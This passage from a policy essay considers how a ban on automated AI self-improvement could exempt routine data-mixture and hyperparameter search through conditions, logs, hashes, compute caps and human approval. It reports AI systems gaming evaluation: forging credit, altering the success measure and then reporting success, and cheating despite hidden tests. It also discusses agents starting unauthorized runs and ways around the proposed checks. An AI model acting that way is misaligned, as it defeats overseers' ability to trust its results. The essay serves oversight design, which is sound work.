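The last objection is that if the drafter leaves the exemption out because no wording is perfect, a broad ban could make ordinary research illegal. Reason criticizes the precursor clause of S. 5493 for covering even reckless violations. Under that clause, a cautious university lawyer might tell a research group to stop using tuning software until a court clarified the law.

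A ban with no exemption would immediately harm a great many people, most of whom will never train a frontier model. The loophole concerns a handful of companies and a kind of work that none of them is known to have completed. For the next year or two, having no exemption would probably do more damage to routine research than a loose exemption would do to the ban. That would change if agents began to contribute to the most important parts of training on their own.

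The objection is right that a broad ban needs some exemption, but the exemption does not have to cover everything called AutoML. An exemption limited to numbers and short lists of options would protect DoReMi, RegMix and a day of classical tuning over 14 settings, without also letting an agent submit an entire training script as another setting.

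## Conditions that could keep an exemption narrow

An exemption for searches over numbers and short lists still needs wording that a company can't stretch to cover an open-ended search. A drafter could attach conditions on what the search may try, what may propose the trials, how much compute the trials may use and who must approve the result. A search that broke any condition would fall under the ban. Each condition would also hinder some work that nobody means to prohibit.

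### A closed list of settings

The exemption could be limited to settings that people have listed in advance, each with an approved range or a short set of values, which would fix the search space. DoReMi and RegMix would qualify because they set domain weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Ferreira and colleagues' search over 14 settings would qualify once people had approved the list. AutoData would not, because its agents write programs.

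Some legitimate searches don't start from a list of options. Developers who use CLIMB's automatic clusters or widen a search range during tuning would have to stop and get a new approval each time.

A company could technically comply with the rule but defeat its purpose by listing a number that stands for a program not yet written. "Filter number, from 1 to 10,000" looks like a range, but if an agent writes filter 4,217 during the search, the number is just a label for a new program. The rule therefore has to require that every value already be fully defined when people approve the list.

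An exemption should also limit the precision of the settings. Seventeen domain weights in steps of 0.1 percentage points allow about 5.5 × 10³⁴ mixtures, so one mixture carries about 115 bits, or roughly 14 characters of text, which is too little to hide a useful program in. An inspector could check this condition with a short script that compares each trial's settings with the approved list.

### No general-purpose model as proposer

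A rule against using general-purpose language models to propose data mixtures or training recipes would separate RegMix's regression from AutoData's agents. It would also affect a lot of current practice. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. The rule would also cover Centaur, whose language model could only replace proposed values for 14 settings. It might cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to suggest a learning rate.

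The drafter would need to define "general-purpose", a problem the European Commission faced with the AI Act. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible and instead used training compute and the model's modalities (such as text or images) as an indication. The compute figure is 10²³ operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy".

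For proposers, this test would be too broad and too narrow. Qwen3's developers report using about 36 trillion training tokens, so by the rule of thumb even the 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train. Guo and colleagues' agent, which only picks from a list, would therefore count as general-purpose, while AutoML-Zero, which searches for new learning algorithms without a language model, would not.

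A company could also train a small specialist model to imitate a frontier model's proposals, a form of distillation. The Commission's guidelines suggest a remedy, because they count the compute that went into the original model toward the distilled model's total, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. It would be harder to stop an engineer from copying a model's suggestions into a settings file by hand and signing as the proposer. An inspector could compare the times of the trials with the company's records of model use, but an engineer who took a model's advice and thought hard about it would leave much the same records.

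### A search space and score that stay fixed

The exemption could require the search space and the objective to stay fixed during the search. Protecting the objective matters most when the proposer can write code. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey article on AI self-improvement, warns that a system that judges its own improvements will exploit gaps between the score and the real goal. One of its examples is EURISKO, a 1981 program that learned to forge credit for discoveries. In *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, 张 (2026) quotes Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, who found that AI systems sometimes changed the measure of success and then reported success.

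The survey article recommends keeping the evaluator and the permissions outside the system's control. Hidden tests also help, but they reduced cheating without eliminating it in AIDE², a system that improved itself over eight days without supervision.

The obvious way around this condition is to split one long search into many short ones. An agent could finish a search on Monday, write a larger search space overnight and start a "new" search on Tuesday. Counting every search for the same target model as one search would prevent this, but it would also restrict engineers who find a bug in their test or test questions in the training data. The rule could let people make such corrections if they record the reason.

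Inspectors can easily check whether the test set or the file that defines the search space has changed. Before the search, the company deposits a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. After the search, the inspector recomputes the hashes and compares them with the deposited ones.

### A cap on total compute

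A useful compute cap would have to count every run in a search, including failed and discarded ones, because each of RegMix's small runs is far below any legal compute threshold. Under a cap of, for example, 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold for systemic risk, RegMix's main search (about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations) and DoReMi's two small runs on The Pile (about 4 × 10²⁰) would qualify for the exemption. The search behind Ye and colleagues' data mixing laws (about 3.4 × 10²¹) would not, although its target model had only 1 billion parameters.

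A cap set as a percentage of the target run would be worse. At 1 percent, it would exclude or nearly exclude all three of these searches, but it would let a frontier company planning a run of 10²⁶ operations use 10²⁴ on its search.

Even a low absolute cap lets an agent run many trials if each one uses little compute. A five-minute trial on one modern graphics processor takes very roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so a cap of 10²¹ would allow about 10,000 trials, or four weeks at the pace of Karpathy's agent. The cap limits how much a company tries, but not what kind of thing it tries.

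A company could appear to stay under the cap by spreading runs across subsidiaries or recording them as debugging. An inspector could compare the log with the total hours the company's processors were busy. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes using meters on a data center's power draw to infer whether it is training models or running them. Large training runs show up as coordinated peaks in power draw. Hundreds of small runs on separate processors probably would not, so the inspector would still depend on the company's own scheduling records.

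### Human approval before a large run

An exemption could require a person to approve the search result before a large run uses it, which would fix the problem at the transfer step. This would usually add little delay, since developers already decide whether to start a large run. But the condition would rule out Aioli, which changes the mixture during the run, unless people could approve a range of mixtures beforehand.

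Human approval is also the easiest condition to satisfy with a signature alone. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for "meaningful human approval remain unclear". Ma told 张 that when AI-written code or analysis gets too long and complex, people struggle to review it and end up asking an AI whose answer they can't easily trust.

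虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI, reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code, but only 11.9 percent of proposed code changes had little human interaction. People are still involved in most changes, but an inspector can't tell from a formal review or a count of interactions whether anyone understood the code.

Approval means most when the reviewer can read the whole result, which is easy with 17 domain weights and hard with a training script of several thousand lines. An inspector could ask what the reviewer saw, how long they had and whether they have ever rejected a result. The inspector could also ask the reviewer to explain one choice in their own words.

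### Logs open to inspectors

Logs don't restrict the search, but most of the other checks depend on them. Their main drawback is that they contain commercially sensitive information. A full record of failed trials would save a competitor months of work, and Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's most informative evidence for similar reasons. Fist and colleagues consider the commercial concerns manageable, though they accept that some especially sensitive information should go only to the government. A university group would have little extra work if its software already records every trial, but more if the law required a special format or secure storage.

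A dishonest company could falsify entries or leave runs out. Falsified entries are fairly easy to find because small runs take little compute to repeat. If a tenth of the entries in a log of 512 runs were false, an inspector who repeated 20 at random would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. Because results vary slightly between processors, the inspector would have to accept close matches. Finding missing runs again requires comparing the log with total processor use, since repeating logged runs can't reveal them.

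Fist and colleagues consider such spot checks, like power meters and AI inspectors that examine secret data and report only a verdict, immature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of technical verification. But they think the threat of legal action may already be enough within one country, because a company that falsifies a log commits an offense that an employee can report.

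### Alternatives to a flat exemption

An exemption draws one line, so everything depends on where it falls. A scale of duties would make mistakes less costly. The Chinese newspaper Economic Observer proposed one in July 2026 in a commentary that a news site republished, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). It has five tiers:

| Tier | What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
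| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed objective | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses or changes structures | Limits on resources and permissions, mandatory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | Special license and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself in a full recursive cycle | No unsupervised development, with top-level security and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

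The commentary adds four "gates" that control what the system may modify, which resources it may use, who evaluates it and when its changes take effect. The evaluation gate would keep any one system from carrying out every step of the cycle alone.

DoReMi and RegMix would fall in tier 2, and AutoData probably in tier 3. But a graduate student's overnight random search also optimizes toward a fixed objective, so a literal reading of tier 2 would require the student to run it in isolation. The scheme would need a minimum size below which tier 2 doesn't apply.

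The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, looks at how a system is set up. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Applied to recipe search, this approach would treat the same frontier model differently depending on its permissions. Letting the model choose among 256 listed mixtures could count as routine, while letting it edit its own successor's training script would not. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement by the whole repeating loop and acknowledges no consensus on which signals should trigger monitoring or a pause.

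A rule about configurations addresses the actual danger more directly than a rule about techniques. But a company can easily change a model's permissions, so an inspector who sees a model confined to a list one day knows little about what it may do the next, unless the company has to report each change.

Clymer and colleagues start from safeguards. Once agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, they want developers to:

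- keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems;
- detect agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs;
- quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks;
- protect critical software from theft.

A company could apply all four without deciding whether its work counts as hyperparameter search. The paper's two thresholds would be harder to write into a statute, because Clymer and colleagues present them as tools for communication, not precise triggers.

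Fist and colleagues would start by asking companies to publish how much compute goes to AI-designed and to human-designed experiments, and how often people review each type of task. They advise against requiring this disclosure by law and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. They would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation draft guidelines on risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight.

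If a company later crossed a threshold for a specified activity, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that activity to safety research, societal resilience or wider use of existing AI. Ordinary tuning would need no exemption because nobody would have listed it as dangerous. But nothing binding happens until somebody sets the thresholds, and Fist and colleagues offer theirs only as illustrations.

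### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is preparing a frontier model under a ban with all six conditions and a cap of 10²¹ operations. It starts with RegMix, using 17 domain weights, 512 small runs and loss on held-out web pages. It then replaces the regression with a frontier model, and later lets that model write new data filters.

| Step | Condition broken | When | What the laboratory would report |
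|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix with its regression | None | – | Its ordinary log and the signed approval |
| A frontier model proposes mixtures | No general-purpose proposer | Before the first proposal | Which model it uses and which trials the model proposed |
| The model writes a filter | Closed list, fixed search space | When the filter enters the search | The filter's code and a sample of the pages it removes |
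| The filter also runs on the test pages | Fixed score | When the test file changes | The change, and the scores on the original pages |
| The 24th batch of 512 runs | Compute cap | When the total passes 10²¹ | All operations, including failed runs |
| The result goes into the large run | Human approval, if nobody has reviewed it | Before the run starts | Who approved it and what they read |

Adding the frontier model changes little at first. The search still returns 17 shares that a person can read, and the model adds little compute. If it uses 100 billion parameters per token and processes 20,000 tokens per proposal, 512 proposals take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 5 percent of what the small runs take. Yet a flat ban would make the search illegal because of this step alone.

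The filters are a bigger change because each one is a program. They also make earlier trials less useful, because a 60 percent share of web pages no longer consists of the same pages after filtering. If the laboratory repeats all 512 runs for each new filter, it reaches the cap on the 24th batch.

The test pages could change by accident. Suppose half of them are easy, with a loss of 2.0, and half are hard, with a loss of 4.0, so the average is 3.0. If the filter runs on every file of web text, including the test file, and removes half of the hard pages, the average falls to 2.67 with the same model. A search that keeps whatever lowers the loss would keep that filter. A reviewer who saw only the falling loss might approve it, but checking the test file's fingerprint would reveal the change.

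Without a ban, the laboratory would have different duties. Under the Economic Observer's tiers, it would move from tier 2 to tier 3 when the model began to write filters, and would then need outside tests. Under Fist and colleagues' metrics, it would report a sharp rise in compute used for AI-designed experiments, but it would first have to decide who "designed" RegMix's random mixtures.

Existing law would require much less. Fist and colleagues find that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. Because the laboratory gave this model its task, the laboratory might have nothing to report.

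The example suggests that the proposer condition is too strict on its own. A drafter could drop it when every option is a number or an inspected item on a closed list, and keep it for searches that can produce programs. The laboratory could then use a frontier model to propose the mixture but not filters.

### Fixed wording and agency review

Any of these conditions could go out of date. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group on frontier AI, argues that a law without a way to update its definitions may soon cover the wrong systems, including models that have proved harmless and missing smaller ones that have become capable. A cap of 10²¹ operations could fail in both ways, because more efficient training would let a search accomplish more under the same cap, and cheaper chips would bring ordinary university projects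 above it.

Better drafting would not produce a perfect definition. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for legislators, starts from the view that no single legal definition of AI is correct, and that the choice of definition affects scope, enforcement and the authority of institutions. The European Commission (2025) included a section on review and update in its guidelines.

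These are good reasons to let an agency revise the conditions. It could add a new kind of routine search to the exemption within months, or close a loophole that companies had begun to use. It could also grant exemptions case by case. Weil and colleagues describe processes in which the company vouches for itself, obtains a certificate from a third party, or gets approval from the regulator, and the exemption can be permanent or temporary. A small search over numbers might need only the developer's own statement, while an agent that writes filters might get approval for six months.

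Giving an agency discretion over the exemption also creates risks. If the ban carries prison sentences, a change in agency guidance could make ordinary work a crime from one year to the next. Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats* objects to giving unelected bodies broad power to define AI norms, and warns that early rules can lock in outdated assumptions and favor large incumbents. The group campaigns on the issue, but Fist and colleagues, who want the government to prepare for automated research, raise a similar concern. Their criteria include that a policy should not create an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A large company can afford lawyers to negotiate an exemption and staff to answer the agency's questions, while a university group may give up the project.

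An agency may also lack the expertise for case-by-case review, which would mostly cause delay without staff who can read a training script. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Institute for Progress has called for a staff of 184.

Weil and colleagues think that legislators can contain these problems with predictable reviews, set procedures and a purpose clause that limits how far updates may go. For an AutoML exemption, the statute could protect searches over numbers and short, inspected lists, and bar the agency from narrowing that protection. The agency would decide only about searches that can produce programs or enlarge their own search space, and its exemptions would expire unless it renewed them. A student tuning a learning rate would not need permission, but a frontier company whose agent writes filters would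 have to request an exemption and show the agency its logs before getting a decision.
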